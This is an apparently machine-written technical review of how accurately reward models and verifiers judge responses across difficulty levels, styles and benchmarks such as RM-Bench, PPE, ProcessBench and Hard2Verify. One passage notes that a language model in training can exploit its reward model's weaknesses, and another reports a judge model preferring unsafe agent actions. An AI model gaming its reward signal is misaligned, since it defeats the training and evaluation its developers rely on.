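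All three levels use the same prompts, so harder problems cannot explain these drops. The levels differ in whether the reward model's style bias helps or hurts its accuracy. SOLAR was more accurate on Hard than on Easy, probably because it rates plainer responses higher.

Converting accuracy to log-odds gives a rough way to separate a reward model's preference for certain styles from its ability to spot errors. Skywork's Normal accuracy is 1.1 in log-odds, rising by 1.0 when style favors the correct response and falling by 1.2 when it favors the incorrect one. Nemotron's is 0.9, rising by 0.5 and falling by 0.7. The two models are nearly equal at spotting errors when styles match, but style affects Skywork almost twice as much.

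Normal accuracy is the better guide to how well a reward model judges content, although it is not perfectly neutral, since the detailed false responses in the factual chat pairs were about 16% longer than the detailed true ones. Normal accuracy also depends heavily on how visible the difference between the responses is. Across all three levels, Skywork averaged 95.7% on safety, where one response refuses and the other complies, and 54.5% on code, where the wrong program may differ from the right one in a single line.

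### Human votes on hard and easy prompts

A direct test of prompt difficulty would compare hard and easy prompts with responses from the same set of language models. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li et al., 2024) comes close to this with a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE). Its first part contains 16,038 votes on responses from 20 models, collected on Chatbot Arena, a website where people type a prompt and choose the better of two anonymous models' responses. The paper reports accuracy separately for the 5,195 hard prompts and for the easy ones, but does not explain how they were sorted.

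The table also shows how closely each reward model's ranking of the 20 language models matches people's ranking, measured by Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones.

| Scorer | Accuracy, hard prompts | Accuracy, easy prompts | Rank agreement, hard | Rank agreement, easy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.4% | 66.9% | 0.93 | 0.92 |
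| Starling-RM-34B | 63.9% | 61.4% | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 61.2% | 63.2% | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.1% | 59.6% | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Average of 13 reward models | 61.1% | 60.7% | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| Preferring the longer response | 59.7% | 59.2% | 0.59 | 0.09 |

Accuracy barely differed between hard and easy prompts. Seven of the 13 reward models did better on the hard prompts and six did better on the easy ones. With about 5,000 votes, chance can shift a score by around 0.7 points, and of the few differences of two or three points, some favored hard prompts and others favored easy ones. Language models acting as judges were no more consistent. GPT-4o scored 3.7 points lower on hard prompts than on easy ones under one set of judging instructions, and the same on both under another.

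For 12 of the 13 reward models, agreement on the ranking of language models was better on hard prompts. A reward model can rank language models well while misjudging many individual pairs, because its mistakes partly cancel over thousands of votes. The rankings may be better because strong and weak models differ more on hard prompts, or because the hard subset contains more votes. Either way, the result does not suggest that reward models do worse on hard prompts.

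The last row of the table shows that preferring the longer response does about as well as Nemotron, a reward model with 340 billion parameters, which is a reason to be careful with all of these figures. Frick and colleagues also report accuracy on the pairs in which people chose the shorter response. On these pairs, Starling-RM-34B fell from 62.9% overall to 39.2% and Athene-RM-70B from 66.6% to 55.8%, while Nemotron rose from 59.3% to 62.7%. The pattern fits RM-Bench, where style also swayed Nemotron less than most models, and suggests that the style problem exists in natural responses as well as in rewritten ones. The size of the drop is less certain, because if people usually prefer longer responses, the pairs in which the shorter one won will include more than their share of careless votes.

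### How disagreement between raters limits accuracy

No reward model can perfectly predict individual votes when people disagree about which response is better. For this reason, Lambert and colleagues put the accuracy ceiling on older preference test sets, including Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, at 60–70%.

Suppose a share $q$ of raters sides with the majority on each pair, and the reward model agrees with the majority on a share $a$ of pairs. If its mistakes are equally common on all pairs, its agreement with a single randomly chosen vote is

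$$\text{measured accuracy} = aq + (1-a)(1-q)$$

If each label matches the majority preference with probability $q = 0.7$, a perfect reward model scores 70%. A model that matches the majority on 90% of pairs scores 66%, and one that matches it on 70% scores 58%, so a 20-point difference in agreement with the majority becomes an eight-point difference in measured accuracy.

In Lambert and colleagues' results, the seven best models on RewardBench had closer scores on a collection of older preference test sets than on Chat Hard, where people had verified which response was better. The models scored between 71.4% and 75.3% on the older sets and between 57.2% and 76.8% on Chat Hard.

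Disagreement among raters can also hide an effect of difficulty. A reward model might match the majority on 80% of easy pairs with $q = 0.70$, and on only 74% of hard pairs with $q = 0.75$. It would score 62% on both. The PPE comparison cannot rule this out, because it is unknown how much raters disagreed on the hard and easy prompts. To hide a large drop in quality, though, raters would have to agree considerably more often on the hard prompts. This is possible if hard prompts expose clear failures, but it is just as plausible that raters agree less when they can't easily check the answers.

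Raters can also make the same mistake. If most people can't follow a difficult derivation, they may vote for the response that looks more professional. A reward model that also favors such responses would match their votes and score well. Its score on hard prompts would then overstate how often it picks the correct answer, and averaging more votes would not help.

### Questions with checkable answers

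Verifiable labels avoid most of these problems, because raters have no reason to disagree when a program passes its tests or an answer matches the key. Lambert and colleagues designed RewardBench on the principle that a good reward model should rank every pair with such a label correctly.

PPE's second part applies this to mistakes that language models make naturally. Frick and colleagues took questions from five established tests, including MATH and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. They sampled 32 answers to each question from one of four language models, then formed pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer from the same model.

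Athene-RM-70B, the best reward model, scored 79% on MATH and 59% on GPQA. All nine reward models with scores on both benchmarks did worse on GPQA, ranging from 63% to 79% on MATH and from 53% to 59% on GPQA. Claude 3.5, acting as a judge, fell from 86% on MATH to 63% on GPQA. These gaps are much larger than the gap between hard and easy prompts in the human votes, and rater disagreement cannot explain them.

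GPQA questions are hard, but the two tests also differ in format. A language model that guesses among four options is right about a quarter of the time, and its reasoning may be no better when it is right than when it is wrong. Unless a scorer can identify the correct answer, it has to rely on the quality of the reasoning and will do no better than chance on such pairs. If half of the GPQA pairs were like this, a scorer that relied on reasoning and chose correctly in 80% of the other pairs would get 65% overall. Lucky guesses could therefore account for a good part of the gap.

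The other three tests show that accuracy can be low even when problems are not difficult. IFEval contains instructions that a short program can check. Athene-RM-70B scored 62% on it, nearly as low as on GPQA, although most people would find these instructions easier than graduate physics.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) found the same weakness in newer models. Its 1,865 prompts, most of them previously unreleased questions from real users, cover six domains. In five domains, the reward model has to pick the one good response out of four, so guessing yields 25%. These include "Precise instructions", which covers demands such as answering without the letter u, and "Focus", which tests whether a response stays on topic. The sixth domain, "Ties", has its own scoring rule. Its questions have several correct answers, and the reward model should rate all of them above every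 wrong one without strongly favouring any.

| Model | Precise instructions | Mathematics | Facts | Ties | Safety | Focus | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 66.3 | 77.6 | 84.6 | 81.2 | 96.7 | 98.4 | 84.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, as judge | 61.9 | 89.8 | 75.5 | 81.1 | 88.1 | 80.5 | 79.5 |
| Claude Opus 4, as judge | 41.9 | 74.9 | 82.7 | 83.7 | 89.5 | 86.2 | 76.5 |
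| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 42.5 | 62.8 | 69.9 | 74.1 | 93.3 | 96.2 | 73.1 |

All four models scored lower on precise instructions than on mathematics, where the problems ranged from school geometry to college calculus. This order would be very surprising if domain scores reflected the difficulty of the prompts. A reward model can probably interpret an instruction to look for the letter u easily, but it processes text in chunks of several letters and learned from people who rarely counted letters.

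The last row shows the 2024 model that fell to 46.6% on RM-Bench's Hard level. Its successor, built on a base model of the same size, scored 24 points higher on precise instructions and 15 points higher on mathematics. Scores from 2024 are therefore a poor guide to how well later reward models perform, even where the same type of weakness persists.

Malik and colleagues trained reward models from several base models. In mathematics, those built on a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters beat those built on Llama models with 70 billion, although larger models usually did better overall. The Qwen models are themselves strong at mathematics, which suggests that judging mathematics depends on being able to do it. This is a reason to expect accuracy to fall once problems exceed what the base model can solve, but the mathematics scores are not split by difficulty, so they do not show where that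 happens.

Leading models score 20 or more points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original, partly because of the format. RewardBench 2 requires a reward model to score the chosen response above three rejected responses instead of one. A model that is right on 90% of pairs will do this 70% to 90% of the time, depending on how its mistakes overlap. The new prompts may also contribute to the drop. Scores on the two benchmarks were less closely related for other developers' models than for those Malik and colleagues trained themselves, which they read as a possible sign that developers had tuned their models to the first benchmark. Both versions remain in use, for instance in *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), which tests language models that judge with written guidance.

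Labels based on checkable answers can also be wrong. Malik and colleagues inspected every mathematics example by hand because software often misreads final answers. For factual questions, two language models had to agree on each label and people checked a sample, so a mistake made by both models could remain.

The sampling also leaves out the hardest prompts. Frick and colleagues dropped most questions on which fewer than 10% or more than 90% of a model's answers were correct. With 32 answers, a question stays in only if between four and 28 are correct. A question with a true pass rate of 2% has less than a one in 200 chance of meeting this condition. The filter is reasonable for comparing reward models, since it removes some lucky guesses and uninformative questions. But PPE's correctness scores describe moderately hard prompts and don't measure whether accuracy falls further when the pass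 rate is below 10%. RM-Bench has a similar limit in mathematics and code, because it includes only problems for which GPT-4o produced at least one correct answer and one wrong one.

### Pairs selected with weaker models

Researchers can define a hard pair as one that weaker models get wrong, instead of relying on style or subject. *Agent-RewardBench* (Men, Jin and colleagues, 2025) does this for agents, which are language models that carry out tasks in several steps, such as booking a trip or navigating a website. Its agents also work with images. For each step, the team collected responses from ten models and formed ten candidate pairs. Three small models judged every pair twice, with the order of the responses reversed the second time, and the team kept the pairs that were of middling or high difficulty for these models. Three graduate students then removed pairs with wrong labels, which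 left 1,136.

The best scorer, Gemini 1.5 Pro, reached only 61.6%, and GPT-4o reached 61.4%. The three models used as filters scored between 38.5% and 49.2%. Their low scores are expected, since the researchers chose pairs partly because these models had failed on them. The scores of small models not used as filters are more informative. Llama-3.2-11B, Qwen2-VL-7B and Phi-3.5-vision scored between 47.8% and 50.4%, about as well as guessing, so the selected pairs are hard for other small models too. It is less clear how much of this difficulty is due to the filter, because these models might also have done badly on the discarded pairs.

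Larger and smaller models had difficulty with different pairs. In planning tasks, GPT-4o scored 73.2% and Phi-3.5-vision 47.8%. In safety tasks, which include misleading pop-up windows and dangerous household actions, Phi-3.5-vision scored 51.9%, GPT-4o 39.2% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 22.4%. Claude scored so far below 50% that it must have systematically preferred the unsafe response. A person would find many of these cases easy. A benchmark built from one group of models' mistakes may therefore miss the weaknesses of another group.

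PPE compares how well reward models judge answers written by weak and strong models. Frick and colleagues expected a strong model's answers to be harder to judge. They rescaled the scores within each prompt to remove offsets between prompts, then computed AUROC separately for each model that wrote answers. For Athene-RM-70B, it was 0.71 on answers from Gemma-2-9B and 0.65 on answers from GPT-4o-mini, which they describe as extremely high-performing. All 13 reward models did worse on GPT-4o-mini's answers than on Gemma's.

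Zhou and colleagues' finding that strong policies make mistakes that are harder to detect would explain this. But the prompts may also be harder. PPE keeps only questions that a model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong, and for a stronger model these tend to be harder. Testing the reward models on both models' answers to the same questions would distinguish between the two explanations. ProcessBench, which the next section covers, allows a more direct test because it grades problems by difficulty.

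### Benchmark accuracy and later results

Accuracy on these benchmarks matters mainly if it predicts how well a reward model works in practice, and it does so well for choosing among finished responses. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick one of 16 responses to prompts from seven tests. The models' average accuracy on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the responses they chose. The mathematics score predicted performance on mathematics and programming tasks especially well.

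For reinforcement learning, the link was much weaker. Malik and colleagues trained language models against 17 reward models. Very low benchmark scores went with poor results, but reward models that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good language models. Some top scorers did badly because they started from a different fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 than the policy did. Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.55 between RM-Bench accuracy and results after training, using Hard accuracy for mathematics and safety and Normal accuracy for code. But they had only four reward models, and the correlation was not statistically significant by the usual standard.

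Frick and colleagues used nine reward models to train copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected responses without reinforcement learning. They collected 12,190 votes on the trained models from Chatbot Arena users. The reward models' accuracy on human preferences predicted these votes better than any other measure they tried. Their agreement with humans on how to rank language models, which had been higher on hard prompts, barely predicted them.

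They also compared ways of combining a reward model's scores on six categories of prompts and response pairs, including hard prompts, easy prompts, code and mathematics. A reward model's lower category scores predicted the votes better than its average did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. They suggest this is because a language model in training can exploit whichever weakness its reward model has. Nine reward models are too few to establish this, and the training did not use reinforcement learning, in which such exploitation should matter more. Athene-RM-70B and Nemotron were both weakest on pairs of similar responses, not on hard prompts.

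## Judging correctness on easy and hard reasoning problems

Preference benchmarks leave out most of the hardest problems and record only which of two answers scores higher. Zhou and colleagues instead graded problems by difficulty and measured how often a verifier accepts correct answers and how often it rejects wrong ones.

One study tested generative verifiers, which end each check with a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect". It used GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and each model both solved problems and checked solutions. The test set had 2,347 mathematics problems (from school exercises to olympiad questions), 1,196 college-level knowledge questions, and 901 questions on logic, reading or graduate-level science.

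Each of the 15 models answered every problem 64 times. A problem's difficulty is its average pass rate across the models, so a problem with an average of 10% counts as hard even if one model always solves it. The researchers then sorted the problems into four equal groups by difficulty.

Verifiers accepted a smaller share of correct answers as problems became harder, with the TPR falling steadily across the four groups in all three subject areas and for every model family. The share of wrong answers that verifiers rejected, the true negative rate (TNR, or one minus the FPR), showed no consistent trend. The same pattern appeared with two other prompts and, in mathematics, with a much larger verifier, Qwen3-235B. It also appeared when difficulty was measured without an answer key, by how much eight answers from a small model disagreed.

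Two reasoning models, which think at length before giving a verdict, differed from the other models in that their TNR fell on harder problems along with their TPR. If this holds for reasoning models in general, they get worse at identifying both correct and incorrect answers as problems get harder.

Part of the fall in TPR may come from verifiers correctly rejecting flawed solutions. Zhou and colleagues counted a response as correct if its final answer matched the key, but they asked verifiers to look for any mistake in the response. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had mathematicians check solutions step by step. Among solutions with the right final answer, 3.5% of those for GSM8K's school problems contained a mistake, compared with 51.8% for Omni-MATH's olympiad-level problems. Rejecting such a solution is reasonable, but Zhou and colleagues' scoring counts it as a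 false rejection.

### How a verifier's own mistakes lead to false rejections

Verifiers often check an answer by solving the problem themselves and comparing results. In one of Zhou and colleagues' examples, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, and Bob then moves a random ball back. The bags end up with the same contents if Bob returns either of the two matching balls among the six in his bag, so the probability is 1/3. A small model gave this answer, but GPT-4o, acting as the verifier, calculated 1/5 and rejected it.

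A simplified verifier shows why this would affect TPR much more than TNR. Suppose it solves a problem with probability $s$ and accepts only answers that match its own. If it gets the problem wrong, a wrong answer from the policy matches its result with probability $m$. Then

$$\text{TPR} = s, \qquad \text{TNR} = 1 - (1-s)\,m$$

Wrong answers to open-ended mathematics problems can take many values, so $m$ is usually small. With $m = 0.1$, a verifier that solves 90% of easy problems and 30% of hard ones has a TPR of 0.90 on the easy problems and 0.30 on the hard ones, while its TNR drops only from 0.99 to 0.93.

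On multiple-choice questions, a verifier's wrong answer is more likely to match the wrong answer it is judging. If there are three options and the verifier always picks a wrong one, it rejects every correct answer and accepts half of the wrong ones. Its balanced accuracy, the average of TPR and TNR, is 0.25, below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Zhou and colleagues found below-chance balanced accuracy on hard language-reasoning questions and attribute it to this effect.

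Real verifiers don't rely entirely on their own solutions. To estimate how often faulty solutions matter, the researchers sampled GPT-4o's checks of 5,000 correct answers at each difficulty level and had another language model look for mistakes in any solution GPT-4o had worked out itself. Such mistakes became more common with difficulty and appeared in 39.1% of the false rejections in the hard group. They are a major cause, but about six in ten of those rejections need another explanation, which in some cases may be flawed reasoning behind a correct final answer.

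### Mistakes by stronger policies

Apart from problem difficulty, a verifier's accuracy also depends on which policy wrote the answers. When Qwen2.5-72B checked mathematics solutions, it rejected 68% of the wrong ones written by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those written by Qwen3-32B, a much stronger model. To keep problem difficulty from causing this difference, Zhou and colleagues used only problems on which every policy had made at least one mistake, and gave each policy equal weight on each problem. Verifiers accepted more than 70% of correct solutions for most pairs of policy and verifier, and this share rose slightly with stronger policies.

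Weak models make mistakes that a reader can spot without solving the problem. When asked for the chance that two random primes have an even sum, Llama-3.1-8B noted that 2 plus an odd prime is odd, but later counted this case as even and concluded that the sum is always even. The verifier caught the contradiction. Zhou and colleagues used a language model to search 98,782 wrong responses for contradictions, basic errors and missing final answers. They found that these became rarer as policies became stronger. A strong model's mistake is more often a missed case at the start of an otherwise consistent argument.

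Errors in the answer keys could exaggerate the effect. When a key is wrong, a strong policy is more likely than a weak one to give the true answer, and a verifier that accepts that answer is marked as having missed a mistake. The researchers used several programs and language models to compare answers with the keys, but these comparisons cannot correct a wrong key. Such errors seem unlikely to explain most of the drop from 68% to 17%.

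This matters for hard prompts because developers tend to use their strongest policies on them. It also narrows the advantage of strong policies once a verifier filters the answers. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-27B's pass rate was 10.3 percentage points higher than Gemma2-9B's. After the researchers discarded the answers GPT-4o rejected, the lead fell to 2.5 points.

### When a more capable verifier helps

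Overall, models that solve more problems also judge answers better, but how much better depends on the difficulty of the problems. For mathematics problems with an average pass rate between 40% and 50%, balanced accuracy rose almost linearly with the verifier's own pass rate (correlation above 0.9).

On harder problems, the benefit of better solving ability levelled off. On problems with an average pass rate between 20% and 30%, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, yet both had a balanced accuracy of about 0.7. On the easiest problems, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly everything, but their balanced accuracy differed by about 0.1, so a model can be able to solve a problem and still miss errors in someone else's solution.

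Zhou and colleagues conclude from the levelling-off that, for the models they tested, a larger verifier is not worth the extra cost on hard problems. But none of those models was good at the hard problems, and a verifier that could solve nearly all of them might do much better. Later results on olympiad proofs support this.

### Finding the first mistake in a solution

*ProcessBench* tests a more demanding skill, finding the earliest wrong step in a step-by-step solution or reporting that there is none. Twelve language models wrote its 3,400 solutions to problems from GSM8K, MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Annotators with doctoral-level mathematical expertise located the mistakes.

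Zheng and colleagues summarise results with an F1 score, here the harmonic mean of two accuracies. If $a$ is the share of flawed solutions in which the scorer finds the exact first mistake, and $b$ is the share of correct solutions it accepts, then

$$F_1 = \frac{2ab}{a+b}$$

A scorer that accepts everything gets an F1 of zero, because it finds no mistakes.

The study compared process reward models (PRMs) with language models prompted to write a critique. F1 was lower on Omni-MATH than on GSM8K for 24 of the 25 models. The exception, Qwen2-7B, scored only 8.4% on GSM8K. The table gives results, in percent, for two PRMs and four prompted models.

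| Scorer (2024) | F1, GSM8K | F1, Omni-MATH | Mistakes located, GSM8K | Mistakes located, Omni-MATH | Correct solutions accepted, GSM8K | Correct solutions accepted, Omni-MATH |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 70.8 | 21.0 | 61.8 | 14.0 | 82.9 | 41.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 68.2 | 44.3 | 53.1 | 29.8 | 95.3 | 86.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 76.2 | 52.2 | 62.8 | 36.6 | 96.9 | 90.9 |
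| GPT-4o | 79.2 | 53.5 | 70.0 | 45.2 | 91.2 | 65.6 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 88.0 | 61.3 | 81.6 | 55.7 | 95.3 | 68.0 |
| o1-mini | 93.2 | 82.4 | 88.9 | 74.8 | 97.9 | 91.7 |

GPT-4o accepted 91% of correct GSM8K solutions but only 66% of correct Omni-MATH solutions. People had checked every step of these solutions, so correct final answers reached through flawed reasoning can't explain the drop. This supports Zhou and colleagues' finding that verifiers reject more correct answers on harder problems. But the size of the effect depends heavily on the model. Qwen2.5-72B still accepted 91% of correct Omni-MATH solutions, and most of its decline on harder problems came from missing mistakes in flawed solutions.

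Scorers locate fewer of the mistakes as problems get harder, while Zhou and colleagues' TNR shows no trend. Much of this difference could come from the task. A scorer that correctly rejects a solution but points to the wrong step fails on *ProcessBench*, and flawed solutions average 8.6 steps on Omni-MATH, compared with 5.3 on GSM8K.

The labels are also less certain on hard problems. The first three annotators agreed on 67% of the flawed GSM8K solutions and 48% of the flawed Omni-MATH solutions. Zheng and colleagues added annotators until three agreed, and discarded the solution if no three of five did. They discarded about 30% of solutions overall, probably including many of the hardest to judge.

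The two PRMs in the table decline by very different amounts, although both use a Qwen2.5-Math base model of about the same size. Skywork-PRM-7B accepts steps that score above a cut-off chosen on GSM8K. Using the best cut-off for Omni-MATH instead only raises its F1 there from 21.0 to 23.1, so the cut-off explains little of its decline. Zheng and colleagues trained the other PRM on PRM800K, in which people labelled each step. They suspect that automatic labels are a weakness of many PRMs, because these labels record whether a step leads to the right final answer, and flawed steps often do on hard problems. The comparison fits this explanation, but the two PRMs also differ in other aspects of their training.

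Agnihotri and Kapoor report newer results for three scorers that give a judgement without writing a critique. The first is a 27-billion-parameter language model, whose judgement is taken from the probability it assigns to each answer option. The second is Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, trained on labelled steps. The third is a decision model, which adds a trained output layer to the same 27-billion-parameter model to return probabilities for the options. Each scorer had 100 labelled solutions for calibration.

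| Scorer (2026 tests) | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Language model, option probabilities | 72.5 | 72.1 | 64.4 | 63.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 81.1 | 77.3 | 65.9 | 64.5 |
| Decision model | 81.6 | 79.9 | 73.6 | 73.7 |

Scores now drop 8 to 17 points from GSM8K to Omni-MATH, compared with almost 50 for Skywork-PRM-7B in 2024. Agnihotri and Kapoor's company built the decision model, so these results need independent confirmation. None of the three models matches o1-mini, which scored 82.4 on Omni-MATH in 2024 but costs more to run because it writes out its reasoning.

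### Proofs from recent olympiads

Most *ProcessBench* problems have a short final answer, which a verifier can check by solving the problem, but it can't check a proof that way. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) contains 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to 80 problems from recent competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad. Of these solutions, 78.5% answer open-ended questions. Expert annotators spent more than 500 hours labelling the 1,860 steps and judged 58% of them correct. They marked a step wrong if it lacked sufficient justification or depended on an earlier mistake.

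The researchers tested 29 verifiers. In the table, a verifier accepts a whole solution only if it accepts every step.

| Verifier | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps rejected | Correct solutions accepted | Flawed solutions rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 94.4% | 78.7% | 85.7% | 93.7% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 94.5% | 61.7% | 88.1% | 79.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.5% | 43.7% | 97.6% | 58.9% |
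| GPT-4.1 | 98.2% | 14.1% | 97.6% | 20.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 89.5% | 22.1% | 55.6% | 78.1% |

The weaker language models in the table accept almost every step, right or wrong, whereas GPT-4o made false rejections on problems with short answers. One probable reason is that a proof has no short answer to compare, so a verifier has no obvious reason to reject a fluent argument. Another is that the proofs come from very strong models, whose mistakes are hard to find. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro stated a general claim but proved it for only one input, and the verifier Seed-OSS-36B accepted the step.

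The PRM in the last row misses most wrong steps, yet it also rejects nearly half of the correct solutions. It accepts about nine in ten correct steps, but a solution has nine steps on average, and one false alarm is enough to reject it. If false alarms were independent, the PRM would accept only about 37% of correct nine-step solutions. It actually accepts 56%, though that figure seems to be based on only 18 fully correct solutions.

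Pandit and colleagues note that the best verifiers are roughly the models that are best at solving such problems. GPT-5's lead over GPT-4.1 is also evidence against a fixed limit on how well models can verify hard problems. The levelling-off that Zhou and colleagues found probably reflects the limited ability of the models they tested. Longer reasoning also helps. Raising gpt-oss-120B from its lowest to its highest reasoning setting increased the harmonic mean of its step-level TPR and TNR from 61 to 75. A majority vote over up to 16 quick checks brought no meaningful gain for the smaller gpt-oss-20B.

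Scores drop sharply from *ProcessBench* to *Hard2Verify*. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B's score for finding the first mistake fell from 78.3 to 37.3, and Llama-3.3-70B's fell from 58.0 to 2.5. Problem difficulty is only one possible cause, since *Hard2Verify* also has stronger policies, more proofs and stricter grading.

Pandit and colleagues also tested whether checking is easier than solving. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each checked their own solutions, and on nearly every problem they judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. The researchers see this as a hopeful sign that a verifier may not need to be as strong as the policy it checks.

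However, the comparison favours checking. Suppose seven of ten steps in a solution are correct. A verifier that accepts all ten without reading them judges seven correctly, matching the policy's success rate. If it rejects one of the incorrect steps and accepts the rest, it judges eight correctly. Strict grading widens the gap because it marks every step that depends on an early mistake as wrong. The policy loses credit for all of them, while a verifier that spots the first mistake can reject the rest with little extra work. The result shows that these models can find some of their own mistakes, but it is weak evidence that they can check proofs they could not write.

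### False rejections and overconfidence

A verifier that rejects correct answers makes the policy look worse than it is. Overconfidence in the policy's answers has the opposite effect. Both errors can occur in the same scorer, and the pass rate $p$ determines which one dominates. The share of answers the scorer accepts, minus the share that are correct, is

$$(1-p)\times\text{FPR} \; - \; p\times(1-\text{TPR})$$

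If the true positive rate falls to 0.6 on hard problems while the false positive rate stays at 0.1, the scorer accepts too few answers when more than 20% are correct and too many when fewer than 20% are. For example, it accepts 30% of answers when 40% are correct and 12.5% when 5% are correct.

Agnihotri and Kapoor's decision model makes both errors. On the hard training problems where its average score overstated the policy's accuracy, it scored only 65% of correct answers above 0.5. With its steady false positive rate of 9–10%, a cutoff of 0.5 would accept about 19% of all answers, close to the 17% that were correct. But around four in ten of the accepted answers would be wrong, and about a third of all correct answers would be rejected. Lowering every score would reduce the overestimate but push even more correct answers below 0.5.

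The best remedy also depends on the task. For problems with short answers, a verifier that is better at solving them should reject fewer correct answers. For proofs, weak verifiers mainly need to reject more wrong steps, so making them more lenient would make them worse.

### Do the results apply to scalar reward models?

Zhou and colleagues tested only prompted language models that write out their checks. A scalar reward model writes nothing, so it can't compare an answer with a written solution of its own. It might still do something similar internally, but they did not test this.

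A Bradley–Terry reward model also has no natural cut-off for accepting an answer. Best-of-N selection depends only on how answers to the same prompt rank against each other, so a fall in TPR would affect it only if the scores of correct answers fell relative to those of wrong answers to the same problem.

Trained scorers seem to get worse at separating correct from wrong answers on harder mathematics. The PRMs in *ProcessBench* return scores without writing a critique, and one of them, Skywork-PRM-7B, did worse on harder collections even with the best cut-off for each. The decision model's AUROC was 0.956 on answers to the full set of MATH training problems and 0.89 on answers to the hard subset. In Frick and colleagues' tests, Bradley–Terry models were also less accurate on GPQA than on MATH, though lucky guesses may explain part of the gap.

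The underlying language model may matter more than the form of the output. In Agnihotri and Kapoor's *ProcessBench* results, the decision model scored higher than the original language model on every collection, but both scored 8 to 9 points lower on Omni-MATH than on GSM8K. On *Hard2Verify*, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B and the prompted Qwen2.5-72B had step-level balanced accuracies of 55.8% and 56.0%. Malik and colleagues' finding that reward models built on Qwen are especially good at judging mathematics is consistent with this.

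None of these comparisons includes a Bradley–Terry model tested on prompts whose difficulty was measured by pass rate. A direct test would be to train one from the same base model as a prompted verifier and have both judge the same correct and wrong answers at each difficulty level. Comparing answers only within each prompt would show whether the reward model ranks answers less accurately on harder prompts or its scores merely shift.

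## Experiments that train on one kind of input and test on another

Harder problems are often further from a reward model's training data. To separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of that distance, researchers can train a reward model on one kind of input, vary one property of the test inputs and measure how its accuracy and confidence change. The most relevant experiments date from 2023 and 2024 and used models that are weak by current standards. Their scores are out of date, but the reasons behind them may still hold.

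### Translated and scrambled text

LeVine and colleagues seem to have been the first to measure how a controlled shift in inputs affects both the accuracy and the calibration of a reward model. They used a small OpenAssistant reward model built on the language model DeBERTa. Its training data included English texts with pairs of summaries, and people had chosen the better summary in each pair. The researchers machine-translated the texts, the summaries or both into French, German and Spanish, and kept the original choices as labels. They defined the model's confidence as its predicted probability that the higher-scoring summary was the better one.

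| Texts | Summaries | Accuracy | ECE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Translating the texts lowered accuracy by two percentage points, and translating the summaries lowered it by almost seven. The choice of language made little difference; with translated summaries and English texts, accuracy ranged from 65.2% for German to 66.4% for Spanish.

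These figures also allow a rough estimate of average confidence. ECE is at least as large as the difference between average confidence and accuracy, and equals it if the model is overconfident in every bin. On that assumption, average confidence was about 87% when everything was in English, 86% with translated summaries and 81% with translated texts. Translated summaries lowered accuracy by seven points but estimated confidence by only one. Translated texts lowered estimated confidence more than accuracy, which is why calibration improved slightly.

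The researchers varied the size of the shift by scrambling words in the summaries at random with increasing probability. At 25%, a sentence about a troubled relationship contains words such as "juryman" and "trombidiid" but is still readable, while at 75% it is close to gibberish. At first, accuracy fell while confidence held steady, so overconfidence grew. With heavier scrambling, confidence also fell quickly, to about the level of accuracy, and the ECE ended lower than for normal English.

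Good calibration on the most heavily scrambled text means little, because a model can achieve it by giving even odds to any two strings of random words, just as a scorer can be calibrated by returning 0.4 for every answer. LeVine and colleagues also doubt that the human labels still apply to such text. The rise in overconfidence under mild scrambling is more informative, and the translated summaries behaved much like text scrambled at about 15%. In this experiment, the reward model was most overconfident on text that still largely resembled its training data. Hard mathematics problems are often worded like easier ones, so they might also produce overconfidence, but the experiment does not test that.

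Strange prompts alone did not cause overconfidence, probably because the two summaries were still in familiar English. A shift in the prompt that changes both scores by the same amount cancels out of the Bradley–Terry formula. Even when the researchers turned the source texts into random words, accuracy and confidence dropped less than they had expected. A model that can still pick the preferred summary without a readable source must be relying largely on the summary itself, for instance on its fluency or length. This shortcut works for summaries to the extent that people tend to prefer well-written ones. The result gives little reassurance about hard prompts, because the shortcut would not work in mathematics, where nobody can tell whether "6.25" is the right answer without reading the question.

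The experiment varied distance from the training data, not difficulty. Machine translation may have blurred the differences between some summaries, making those pairs harder for anyone to judge, but the researchers did not measure this. They say that random word changes do not represent any real-world shift.

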